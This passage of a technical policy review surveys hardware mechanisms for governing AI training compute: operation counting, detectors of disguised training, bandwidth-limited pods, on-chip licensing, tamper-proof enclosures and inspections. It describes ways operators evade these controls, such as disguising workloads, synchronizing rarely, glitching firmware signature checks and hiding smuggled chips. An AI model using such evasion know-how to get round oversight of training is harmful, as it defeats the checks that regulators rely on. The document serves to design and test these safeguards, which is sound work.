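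The same operations can count toward the training totals of several models. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and then makes five specialized versions, using 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> more for each. The chips have performed 10<sup>25</sup> operations altogether, but each version's total is 9.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The base model's operations would count once toward a limit on the owner's total computing. Under a limit on the training of each model, they would be included in all five versions' totals, none of which would reach 10<sup>25</sup>.

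Missing records make the total too low. If the developer in the example left out 1,000 of the 10,000 chips, the total would fall to 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below the EU threshold. O'Gara and colleagues warn that verifiers need to know which devices were in a cluster to rule out selective reporting. Work spread over several data centers or cloud providers is even harder to add up.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests accounting for chip-hours instead. A data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier confirms as much of it as possible, and the data center then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

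The example run uses about 6.9 million chip-hours at 40 percent of the chips' peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose a data center has 20,000 such chips, which provide 14.4 million chip-hours in 30 days, and the verifier confirms 8 million of them. The remaining 6.4 million are too few for the run at that speed, but they could be enough if the owner used 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 can perform twice as many operations per second. At half of that higher peak, the run would need only 2.8 million chip-hours. The verifier has to assume a speed that the owner cannot exceed, and also count unexplained hours from earlier months and other sites.

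### Hard cases for a count of operations

The H100's higher speed in 8-bit arithmetic also raises the question of what counts as one operation. Number formats with fewer bits are less precise but let a chip do more operations per second. If a rule counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, a developer who switches to 8-bit arithmetic gets less precision for the same allowance. If the rule gives operations in shorter formats less weight, the meter has to record the format, and measuring tensor core activity alone is not enough. Pedersen and colleagues followed a training run on 6,144 GPUs. When the run switched from a mixture of formats to 16-bit arithmetic only, as it sometimes did, the number of operations per second stayed about the same, but the tensor cores were active for more of the time.

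Idle time matters most for meters that count cycles or hours. On one job with 256 H100s, a debugging option left on by mistake kept the tensor cores idle for most of each training step. Turning it off increased their use 2.5 times. Before the fix, the same training would have used up about 2.5 times as much of a license measured in clock cycles. Cycles are therefore a poor basis for a precise limit, but they are still useful as a ceiling.

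Operation counts alone don't distinguish training from inference, because both multiply matrices. If the 10,000 chips in the example served a finished model to customers at the same rate for 29 days, their counters would again show 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A regulator would need a way to infer the kind of workload, or receipts that showed whether the results went into new weights. Even then, the boundary is unclear in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and then trains on them, so the inference is part of making the new model.

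Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, can add capabilities with few operations. A meter that starts at zero when fine-tuning begins misses almost all the computation used to produce the final model. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways around a compute threshold: fine-tuning, transferring capabilities from a larger model, enlarging a model after its initial training, and using more computation when the model answers questions. Receipts could carry the base model's count forward if its developer had kept them. They would not show how much more capable the fine-tuned model had become, so a regulator would still have to test it.

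### Three architectures

Ansari compares three ways to build a meter into or around an AI chip.

Petrie's later licensing design spreads the meter across the chip in thousands of small security blocks, each with its own countdown. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. Having so many blocks provides redundancy, but Ansari notes that they are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. The design would not work on existing chips, because manufacturers would have to build the blocks into new ones. A countdown on each chip also does not by itself give the total computation used in a training run.

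FlexHEG puts the meter in its separate, enclosed processor. Because this processor monitors the chip's instructions and data transfers, it can issue the receipts needed to join records. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but it is also a single point of failure. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the processor, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much this would slow the chip.

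The cheapest option is to adapt the counters that chips already have. It is also the least secure, since the counters are accessible through firmware interfaces. Ansari considers it the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat.

Ansari suggests using adapted counters first, for domestic rules and cooperative cloud providers, and enclosed processors for international agreements. Tests by Pedersen and colleagues support the first part of this plan by showing that existing counters can give useful estimates when the operator is honest. Stronger meters are further away. Ansari cites a CNAS estimate that chips with such mechanisms, once developed, would need another four years to become sufficiently widespread. Ansari also cites Barnett and colleagues, who rate on-chip mechanisms as having "low technological readiness" because no working prototypes exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG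 prototype, but it measures the chip's power use and does not count its operations.

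## Limiting workloads and cluster size

Operation counts do not distinguish training from inference, so counting operations is not enough to enforce a rule against large training runs. A verifier can also try to identify what the chips are computing, which Shavit's logs would allow after the fact. Alternatively, the hardware can make large training runs so slow that verifiers do not need to identify them.

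### Signs of training

AI chips mostly perform multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Ansari reports that RAND researchers proposed using the share of these operations among all instructions to identify AI workloads. This share is little help in distinguishing training from inference, because both consist mostly of these operations.

In both training and inference, the model processes data in a "forward pass". Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much as running only the forward pass on it. The optimizer update mostly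 moves data in and out of memory. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the update causes a brief, deep dip in a chip's power use.

A power meter for the whole building might also detect a large training run, because the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, which makes their power use rise and fall regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that tracks this pattern even when its speed changes. Total energy use is a less reliable sign of training. Ansari notes that training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW, but a climate simulation could draw just as much.

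Cloud providers can see other signs of a large training run. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) expected the largest runs to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with characteristic traffic between the chips and little traffic to the internet. In six interviews, providers told them that companies often already collect such data to improve their services.

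### What the 95 percent figure measured

Ansari cites an accuracy of 95 percent in identifying AI training across ten model architectures. The figure comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022), in which Weiss, McDonald and colleagues instead took 3,430 deep learning jobs from a computing cluster at MIT and tried to identify which neural network each job was running.

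The data came from *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), for which Tang, Chen and colleagues ran ten families of common networks, with 26 variants in all, on Nvidia V100 GPUs and labeled the jobs by hand. Seven sensor readings described each GPU's activity, memory use, temperature and power. Jobs that used several GPUs produced several recordings, so Weiss and colleagues had 19,481 in total. They trained classifiers on 80 percent of these and tested them on the rest. Their best methods divided each recording into equal parts, summarized each part by its average or its variation, and identified the network at least 95 percent of the time.

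All the jobs were AI training, so the test could not measure how well a classifier separates training from inference or from scientific computing. The test may also have been easier than it looks, because Weiss and colleagues seem to have divided the data by GPU rather than by job. Recordings of the same job could then have appeared in both the training and the test data.

Heim and colleagues give other reasons why such results may not carry over to a commercial data center. Researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, with standardized software and few hardware configurations. Even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each error triggers a report to a regulator. If a provider ran 10,000 lawful jobs and 10 forbidden ones, a classifier that was 95 percent accurate on both kinds would flag about 500 lawful jobs and 9 or 10 forbidden ones, so only about 2 percent of its alarms would be correct.

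Heim and colleagues would reduce this problem by looking only at customers with enough hardware for a very large training run. The provider would ask these customers to declare what they were doing, compare the declaration with the classifier's result and investigate unclear cases.

### Tests against disguised training

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against operators who disguise their work. Several researchers have since done so. Besides the three 2026 papers above, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that compares a chip's electrical current with recordings of the work its operator has declared. The last column of the table gives the results for the hardest disguises that were new to the detector.

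| Study | What it measured | Main result | Hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in sensors of nine GPU models, once a second | 98.2% of recordings classified correctly | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current supplied to one H200, with an external probe | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current supplied to one H200, with an external probe | At least 99.9% of five-second periods of training detected | Same result for five kinds of disguise |
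| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power meter for a data center | At least 96% of training runs detected within five minutes | 27% detected within five minutes; 87% within a day |

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari disguised training in new ways and then retrained the classifier on the results. In the last round, the side hiding the training could study the previous classifier, and some of its disguises succeeded up to 94 percent of the time. After retraining, the classifier caught all the disguises it had seen, but new ones could still get past it. However, it detected at least 99.6 percent of disguises that spread training over several GPUs, even when they were new to it, which is encouraging because large training runs need many GPUs.

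Disguises also slow training. The four that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise varied the amount of work between updates. When they trained a 30-million-parameter language model this way, it needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same quality. That figure may differ for larger models, but if it held, a 30-day run would take about 58 days on the same chips. An imperfect detector could therefore still make a forbidden run much more expensive.

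In Kimpson's method, the verifier records the current while the chip does permitted work and later flags anything that looks different, so the verifier doesn't have to anticipate disguises. The method found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a practical system would have to look for patterns across many chips before alerting an inspector.

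The reference recordings are this method's weak point. When Kimpson left out recordings of an idle chip, the monitor raised an alarm almost whenever the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. But if an operator secretly trains a model while the verifier records the references, the monitor can later miss training without raising any false alarms. The verifier can test the monitor by running known training jobs, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every corrupted reference.

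All these methods also depend on trustworthy measurements. Built-in sensors need the same protection as a meter, from the sensor to the signed report, and Rahman and Tajdari call for secure boot of the monitoring software. An external probe doesn't rely on the operator's software but requires access to the building, probably with continuous monitoring on site. A meter for the whole building needs less access, but regular batches of inference can look like training in its readings. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm in the power draw. If so, the verifier would have to measure closer to the chips.

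The physical tests used at most eight GPUs at a time, and the data center results come from a simulation. Together, they make it plausible that a verifier could recognize disguised training, but nobody has shown this on a cluster of thousands of chips.

### Checking the program and its data

Regulators may need information that electrical signals cannot provide. The 2023 US executive order, for example, set a separate reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequence data. A power meter may reveal training, but it cannot show whether the data are DNA sequences or ordinary text. An inspector with access to the code and data could determine this, and also check the model's design and whether the developer ran a required safety test.

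Such access would expose some of a developer's most valuable secrets. Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable to require cloud providers to read customers' code and data, which providers normally do only with permission, for maintenance, or when the law compels them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests giving a verifier temporary access to the code to obtain correctly labeled examples for a classifier. The developer would reveal its code once instead of continuously, but the verifier might still remember or copy it.

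Attested software could reveal less. The developer and the verifier would agree on a checking program, such as one that searches the training data for biological sequences. The program would run in a trusted execution environment, and the verifier would receive only an attested result. The verifier would also need proof that the developer had trained on the same data, since the developer could otherwise submit a harmless dataset for checking. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had explored such checks less for training than for finished models, and that nobody had fully validated them in commercial use. They also noted that a 2023 method by Choi and colleagues for verifying training data still required showing sensitive data to the verifier.

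Sensor readings raise privacy concerns too. Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because the sensors do not read code, data or weights, but the MIT results show that similar readings can identify the network a customer is running, which might be useful to a competitor. More detailed measurements can reveal more, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks. Their own classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many measurements per second, so a verifier could record less detail and still recognize training.

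### Fast links inside a pod

A hardware limit could take effect when a particular workload is detected. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes slowing AI work on demand while other programs continue normally. Export controls limit the whole chip's performance at all times, and a complete shutdown would also stop unrelated work. Slowing only AI work is more precise than either, but if a classifier triggered the slowdown, its mistakes could slow lawful jobs.

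RAND's Fixed Set design reserves fast communication for the approved members of a pod, so it needs no classifier. In the BIS example from 2023, a pod could have up to 256 chips and an outside connection limited to 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s).

The size limit and the speed limit only work together, because an owner could otherwise join many pods into one large cluster or build a single pod large enough for any training run. If each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, a pod of 256 chips needs about 113 days for 10<sup>24</sup> operations and about three years for 10<sup>25</sup>. The same number of chips, each ten times as fast, could finish the larger run in about 113 days, so regulators would have to reduce the permitted size as chips improved.

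*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar arrangement with pods of 128 chips. Each pod's outside connection would be fast enough for the text a model receives and produces, but too slow for the data chips exchange during training. A pod that produced 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, at about four bytes each, would send only 0.4 megabytes per second. The paper describes this approach as especially promising because it would probably need only minor changes to existing technology. Verifiers would need physical access to the chips but would not have to see any code.

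The limit would also affect lawful work. A climate simulation that needed several pods to exchange large amounts of data would slow down just as AI training would.

### Synchronizing a 70-billion-parameter model

The speed limit works because chips that train a model together have to synchronize. Suppose several chips each have a copy of a 70-billion-parameter model and train it on different data. After each step, they have to combine their proposed changes to the weights so that the copies stay identical.

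At two bytes per parameter, one set of changes takes up 140 GB. In a common method of combining them, each chip sends about twice this amount, or 280 GB, half to add up the changes and half to distribute the result. This takes about 0.6 seconds at 450 GB/s, the one-way speed of the fast links on an Nvidia H100, and 280 seconds at 1 GB/s.

The table assumes that each step also involves 10 seconds of computing and that the chips do not compute while they synchronize.

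| Link speed | Synchronization | Average synchronization time per step | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 GB/s | Every step | 0.6 seconds | 30 days |
| 1 GB/s | Every step | 280 seconds | About 820 days |
| 1 GB/s | Every 500 steps | 0.6 seconds | 30 days |

In the BIS example, the whole pod shares the 1 GB/s connection. The chips would therefore combine their changes over the fast links before sending one set, again about 280 GB, to the other pods. If all 256 chips sent their changes separately, each synchronization would take about 20 hours. BIS would only need to limit traffic in one direction, because every pod has to both send and receive.

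### Training with fewer synchronizations

The last row of the table shows how an owner could get around the limit. Each pod trains its own copy of the model for 500 steps before the pods combine their changes. The exchange still takes 280 seconds, but spread over 500 steps it adds about 0.6 seconds to each. The slow connection then adds no more time per step than the fast one did when the pods synchronized at every step.

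The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model could turn out worse or need more training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites 2025 research by Douillard and colleagues that achieved comparable performance with much less communication between chips. The paper concludes that limits like Fixed Set may offer modest benefits in the near term but could quickly become less effective. Ansari's 2026 review lists distributed training among the main threats to governance based on computing power, and cites a claim that bandwidth can be reduced a hundredfold. If that claim holds, the example would involve 2.8 GB per step, which would take 2.8 seconds to transfer at 1 GB/s.

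*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges this problem but still favors bandwidth limits. One way to defend them is to slow the outside connection to 2 megabytes per second, which would bring the average delay back to 280 seconds per step even if the pod synchronized only every 500 steps. The pod could still serve text to many customers, but loading a new 140 GB model would take about 19 hours. An owner could also respond by synchronizing only every 5,000 steps, if the model still learned well enough.

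Smaller pods are another option, because training needs more memory than inference. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, while a finished model may need only two. Eight of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs have about 2.3 terabytes of fast memory, so they could hold a finished trillion-parameter model, which takes up 2 terabytes, but not the 16 terabytes needed to train it. Pods of this size would not prevent training of the 70-billion-parameter model in the example, which would need only 1.1 terabytes. Storing part of the training state in cheaper memory would weaken the limit for larger models too.

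A verifier could also combine bandwidth limits with the recognition methods described above. Chips within each pod would still synchronize at every step, so the pod's power use should still follow a regular pattern even if the pods rarely communicated with one another. But the verifier would have to monitor many more sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that data centers with about 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, so an agreement might have to cover even relatively small data centers.

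## Where enforcement sits, from the die to the data center

Designers could build a limit on traffic between pods into the chip's circuits, its firmware, a network card or the building's cabling. The rule would be the same in each place, but the location would affect what the hardware could detect, who could alter the limit and how long it would take to introduce, which could be anywhere from weeks to almost eight years.

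### Circuits on the die

A rule built into the silicon is the hardest kind to change, for the owner and everyone else. Signals that stay on the chip are also much harder to falsify than signals that cross a circuit board.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, works out the design with thousands of small security blocks, mentioned earlier as a way to build a meter. Each block controls a simple piece of logic that the chip cannot do without. One block might control addition, while another controls a switch that sends data left or right depending on the address. Each block works independently:

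1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the logic it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes on to the license issuer.
3. The issuer signs a license that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance.
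5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops its logic again.

The blocks stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded place with no internet connection.

If even a small part of the chip fails, its computations give wrong results. An attacker would therefore have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie notes that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker has to succeed only once. He mainly wants to stop a secret project with perhaps $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Such a project could spend up to $100,000 per chip, so the blocks would be secure enough if defeating them cost more than that.

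The blocks would take up little of the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures has about 9,000 logic gates, which account for most of the 40,000 transistors in each block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, which is the 0.5 percent given earlier. Ansari considers 40,000 transistors barely enough if each block also has defenses against physical attack, but even blocks five times as large would use only 2.5 percent of the chip's transistors.

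The blocks' permanence is a bigger problem than their size. A flaw in them could stop lawful work, and no update could fix their circuits. Petrie expects the chip industry's usual design checks to reduce this risk. The built-in public key is also permanent. This prevents the owner from replacing it, but it also prevents the issuer from doing so if someone steals the matching private key. Besides shared signing, Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips.

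Owners of isolated data centers may also object that they could not easily check whether the chip was leaking secrets. At 16 bytes per random number, 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes for every renewal, and random numbers look the same as encrypted data.

This is still a paper design. Petrie reports no test chip, and Ansari places hardware off-switches in a category for ideas without working prototypes.

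It also could not cover chips already sold. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new circuits to all leading AI chips might take one to four years. Using data from the research institute Epoch AI, they estimate that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for developing the most advanced models, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work. The total would be longer if the stock of chips grew more slowly than it has, because older chips would then remain a larger share of that stock.

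### Firmware

Firmware can run on the same die without new circuits. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors for management, security and similar tasks. Some make up the GPU System Processor, which has access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. Firmware there could observe almost all of the chip's activity and stop it. Like Petrie's earlier licensing design, it could reach suitable chips already in use within about a year if their owners installed it.

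The chipmaker usually controls the chip's firmware through its signing key, but other companies write the firmware for some components around the chip. A regulator might therefore be able to choose which company to work with.

The signature check at startup is a single point of failure. On chips without suitable protection, a well-timed physical disturbance can make the check accept unsigned firmware. An attacker who managed this would not have to repeat it for thousands of separate blocks, as they would in the embedded design. Outside auditors would also find it hard to confirm what firmware on a proprietary chip does.

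### A separate chip on the board

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, preferred to put FlexHEG's secure processor on a separate chip. One reason was trust, since outsiders can audit a small, open design more easily than part of a closed AI chip. The same processor could also work beside AI chips from different makers. The weak point of this design is the supply chain, because someone could intercept AI chips before the secure processor is added. Designers could pair the two chips cryptographically so that neither the first owner nor a thief could run the AI chip without the secure processor, but this would probably require help from the AI chip's maker.

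What a separate chip can observe depends on how it connects. Petrie and Aarne describe several versions that technicians could add to existing machines:

- A sensor outside the chip can measure its power use but cannot read its data.
- A card in a spare expansion slot might read the GPU's memory directly, which Nvidia allows for other companies' devices. When they wrote, Nvidia's trusted execution environment blocked such access, so the two features would have to be reconciled.
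- A replacement for the server's management module would be easy to install, since newer modules simply plug in. It could measure power use and perhaps read memory. But it is not on the main data path, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings.

A chip that monitors an AI chip can block a forbidden job only if data or instructions must pass through it or it has some other control over the AI chip. Plug-in versions also need physical protection because an owner can try to unplug them.

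### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof construction

The simplest protection is to make tampering visible afterwards, which works only if someone comes to inspect. Inspectors could adapt the seals and round-the-clock cameras used for nuclear material, and most data centers already have cameras. Petrie and Aarne mention Cold War seals that people could apparently defeat, but they think it would be hard to do this to a large share of a data center's chips without anyone noticing. Layering different seals and sensors would make it harder still.

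A tamper-proof enclosure has to react to tampering by itself. In a typical design, a fine mesh of conducting wire runs through the walls, and a circuit constantly measures its electrical properties. If a drill or probe breaks the mesh, the measurements change and the enclosure responds, for instance by erasing the keys inside. Other sensors detect radiation, lasers and unusual voltages or temperatures. A battery keeps them running when the power is off, and Petrie and colleagues would treat the loss of the battery as an attack too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* separates the circuit that detects tampering from the processor that checks the rules, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

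Some enclosures combine the two approaches. The device derives its secret key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure wall. Cutting the wall changes them and destroys the key, so the chip can no longer sign valid reports. This design needs no battery, but deriving the key can take seconds, while active sensors respond in about a millisecond. A fast attack might therefore succeed unless the enclosure also has active sensors.

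Protection can also start on the circuit board. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing the security processor next to fragile parts, such as tamper sensors or the chip's data connections, so that anyone who got through the enclosure would risk breaking those parts while trying to reach the processor.

IBM and a company called Private Machines sell small cryptographic devices that are designed to be tamper-proof and certified at the highest level of FIPS 140, a US government security standard. Nobody has publicly broken the current devices, though researchers did break an older IBM one. Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably defeat even the best enclosures available, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate. For an export rule covering thousands of chips, that cost matters more than whether someone can open one enclosure in a laboratory.

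### Cooling and repair

AI chips produce far more heat than the devices that such enclosures protect today. Petrie and colleagues calculate what would happen if the heat had to pass through a solid copper wall. The temperature difference across the wall is:

ΔT = P × L ÷ (A × k)

The temperature difference across a copper wall is PL/(kA), where P is the heat in watts, L the thickness of the wall, A the area of the chip and k the thermal conductivity of copper, which is 401 watts per meter per degree. For a chip of 820 square millimeters that gives off 700 watts behind 2 centimeters of copper, the difference is a little over 42 °C. If the outer surface stays at 20 °C, the chip runs at about 62 °C. With 1,200 watts from the same area, it would run at about 93 °C. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, though over a larger area.

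A thinner wall would carry heat better but leave less room for sensors. The alternative is to put the cooling equipment inside the enclosure and use air or liquid to carry the heat out. Air could cross the boundary through a metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, and radio measurements could detect changes in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so no coolant would cross the boundary.

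The need for repairs affects how much hardware to enclose. An enclosure can surround one chip, a board, a server tray or a whole rack. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they do not have to fit closely around a particular chip. But they are more likely to contain something broken, and opening them for repairs gives an owner a chance to interfere. In the study of 1,056 GPUs mentioned earlier, about 0.45 percent needed replacement each year. At that rate, a tray of four GPUs has about a 2 percent chance of needing a replacement each year, and a rack of 72 has a 28 percent chance. Failures of pumps, memory and cables would raise these chances.

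Manufacturers could instead seal a few spare chips inside. With two spares, about 92 percent of such racks would get through three years without running short of working GPUs, if failures were independent. Petrie and Aarne note that spares suit Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, where the chips connect through central switches. Spares are harder to use in the grid of Google's AI chips, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. Attackers also gain more from breaching a large enclosure, since doing so exposes every chip inside.

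### The server's software

An outside company can most easily start with software on the server's CPU, because this needs no new hardware and no change to the AI chip. The CPU's trusted execution environment can sign a record of the programs and data that the server loads. An auditor with the full logs can then check which program trained a model. According to Petrie and Aarne, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on such records in 2025.

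This gives good visibility into work the developer runs in the protected environment, but it does not stop the developer from running other work outside it. Software can therefore support a claim about a training run but cannot enforce a limit by itself. Gaps in the records would have consequences, however, if an issuer renewed operating licenses only for chips with acceptable records.

CPU makers have to balance security against speed and cost, and researchers sometimes find serious flaws in trusted execution environments that attackers can exploit without physical access to the hardware. Petrie and Aarne think the software approach may be good enough for domestic rules, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. For rules between rival governments, they see it as a stopgap that needs support from inspections, extra sensors and intelligence.

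### Network equipment

A network card handles the traffic between a server and the rest of the cluster, so a rule enforced there can cover jobs that use many servers. The card can observe the traffic and block it. Data center operators can replace these cards without changing the GPU, and Amazon already fits its own in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. But GPUs in the same rack communicate mainly over their own fast links, so a job that fits in one rack could largely avoid the card.

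Moving the check closer to the chip would show more but require faster equipment. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, 900 with other GPUs over NVLink and 128 over the PCIe link toward the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting data takes roughly 75 operations per byte. Encrypting all memory traffic would therefore require computation equal to about 11 percent of the chip's peak, compared with 3 percent for NVLink and 0.5 percent for PCIe.

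Encryption can also limit the size of a cluster. Before a job starts, the security processors list which chips will exchange data. An outside authority approves the list and supplies the keys, so a chip not on the list cannot read what the others send. Unlike a fixed pod, this arrangement allows a different group of chips for every job. The authority would also learn how each cluster is set up. Some switches do arithmetic on the data that pass through them, so they would have to be included in the scheme and given the same protection.

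A network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable without interfering with it, does less but could be ready sooner. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes taps that, like the firmware in Shavit's scheme, give the verifier only hashes while the owner stores the data. The owner must later supply randomly chosen samples of that data to an isolated computer, which checks them. The taps would be simple devices made from existing components, and Cankaya wants them to take weeks or months to install and to cost less than 10 percent, and ideally less than 1 percent, as much as the hardware they monitor. These are targets from a draft that invites criticism. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, still list both the taps and the analysis of the captured data as unsolved problems.

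### The facility

The building is the outermost layer. Inspectors there can count chips, examine seals and follow cables. Guards can stop people from bringing equipment in or taking it out, but neither guards nor inspectors can see what a chip is computing.

Cankaya proposes that cameras, sensors or guards continuously monitor who enters, which devices they touch, whether the servers emit suspicious radio or sound signals, and whether anyone has moved the verifier's cables. Inspectors would check a random sample of seals and other equipment. These measures are central to the proposal because Cankaya does not expect seals or tamper-proof enclosures alone to be enough against a capable government in the near future.

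Data centers may adopt some physical security measures for their own protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which aims to prevent the theft of AI models, calls for entrances that admit one person at a time, protected cabling, and shielded enclosures for racks that process the most sensitive models. These measures would also make it harder to tamper with a governance mechanism, but they would not be enough, because they keep outsiders away from the hardware and a verifier may have to guard against tampering by the owner.

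Facility measures work with chips of any age and need little new technology, but people have to carry them out and can do so only at sites they know about.

### What firmware cannot report

Suppose a data center has 10,000 registered chips with licensing firmware. They all send valid, accurate reports, and the counts add up to less than the legal limit. The owner has also installed 1,000 smuggled chips that never received the firmware. The verifier receives no reports from these chips and has no reason to expect any, so the reports it does receive look complete.

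An inspector who counted the chips would find 11,000. Checking the serial numbers of 32 chips chosen at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was not in the registry. The extra chips might also show up on the building's electricity meter, because 1,000 unregistered chips at 1,200 watts each draw 1.2 megawatts. The inspector would have to rely on the firmware to learn how much training the registered chips had done, because inspecting the racks would not reveal it.

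Combining layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two layers each miss 20 percent of violations independently, only 4 percent get past both. But if both rely on the same signing key, a single theft could defeat them both. Baker and colleagues therefore look for approaches that are largely independent. Besides security features in the chips, they consider network taps, physical sensors and three approaches that rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These last three could also help find a secret data center, which chips, taps and inspectors at declared sites would miss.

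### Was the chip made as designed?

Mechanisms on the die work only if the factory builds the chip as intended. A security block gives no protection if someone disconnected it from the essential logic before production, and a hidden circuit could let a privileged user bypass it. The industry association SEMI warns that such changes can enter at several points in the supply chain, pass standard tests and activate only under certain conditions.

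Verifiers would have to check both the chip's design and the finished chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that international inspectors evaluate the design and then test a small random sample of chips. It also proposes placing inspectors and cameras in the factories, which it considers feasible in less than a year. Petrie proposes taking some finished chips apart and photographing their circuits.

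The number of chips verifiers must examine depends on how the chips were altered. Factories print the circuits of a whole production run from the same set of masks, so a change to the masks appears in every chip, and examining one chip could be enough if verifiers recognized the change. If someone had altered only 1 percent of the chips, verifiers would have to take apart about 300, as in the earlier inspection example. Putting the security circuits on the AI chip's own die makes it harder to alter only some of the chips, because the same masks print the security circuits and the rest of the chip.

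Recognizing the change is the difficult part. Baker and colleagues list deciding whether a scanned chip matches the code that describes its design as an open problem. Methods that leave the chip intact would allow more chips to be sampled. Effendi Leobandung of IBM presented one that searches production data for signs of malicious changes to chips, at an event described by the US standards agency NIST (2026). *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available techniques and concludes that none is sufficient alone. It recommends using several at once, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips, and having neutral organizations run the checks because factories are reluctant to share their data.

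A verifier can also rely less on any one chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same check on three security processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result. Cankaya assumes that neither government will trust a chip made by the other, so each would repeat the important calculations on its own hardware and compare the results. This avoids the unsolved problem of proving that an advanced chip contains no hidden changes, but it requires more equipment and loses the main advantage of a mechanism on the die, which is that it can work without anyone watching.

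### The layers compared

The times in the table are estimates or targets, and none comes from a large deployment.

| Layer | What it can observe | What it can block | Who can alter it | Time to introduce | Can it reach chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits on the die | Operations inside the chip | Any function the circuits control | Nobody after production, except by physically editing the chip | 3.7 to 7.9 years, including replacement of older chips | No |
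| Firmware | Almost everything in the chip | The whole chip | The holder of the signing key, usually the maker | About a year | Yes, if the chip is suitable and the owner installs it |
| Separate chip on the board | Power use, memory or traffic, depending on its connection | Data or instructions that must pass through it | The holder of its update keys; the owner, if it is easy to remove | Several years for a full design, less for a simple sensor | Only with plug-in versions |
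| Sealed enclosure | Attempts to open it | Further use after tampering, if it is tamper-proof | Whoever seals or repairs it | 18 months to 4 years for adequate security | Possibly, with extra assembly work |
| Server software | Programs and data in the protected environment | Little, because the owner can run other software | The owner, though attestation can reveal the change | Soonest, since it uses existing hardware | Yes, on suitable servers |
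| Network equipment | Traffic between servers | Unapproved connections; a tap blocks nothing | The data center operator and the holders of the equipment's keys | Weeks or months for taps, longer for new network cards | Yes |
| Facility | Chips, people, cables and total power use | Movement of people and equipment | The operator, guards and inspectors | Inspections are possible now | Yes, at known sites |

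## Fixed rules and updatable rules

A mechanism's location partly determines who can change its rule after the chip ships. Designers can wire a limit on link speed permanently into the silicon or store it in a signed file that takes minutes to replace. The table shows five degrees of updatability.

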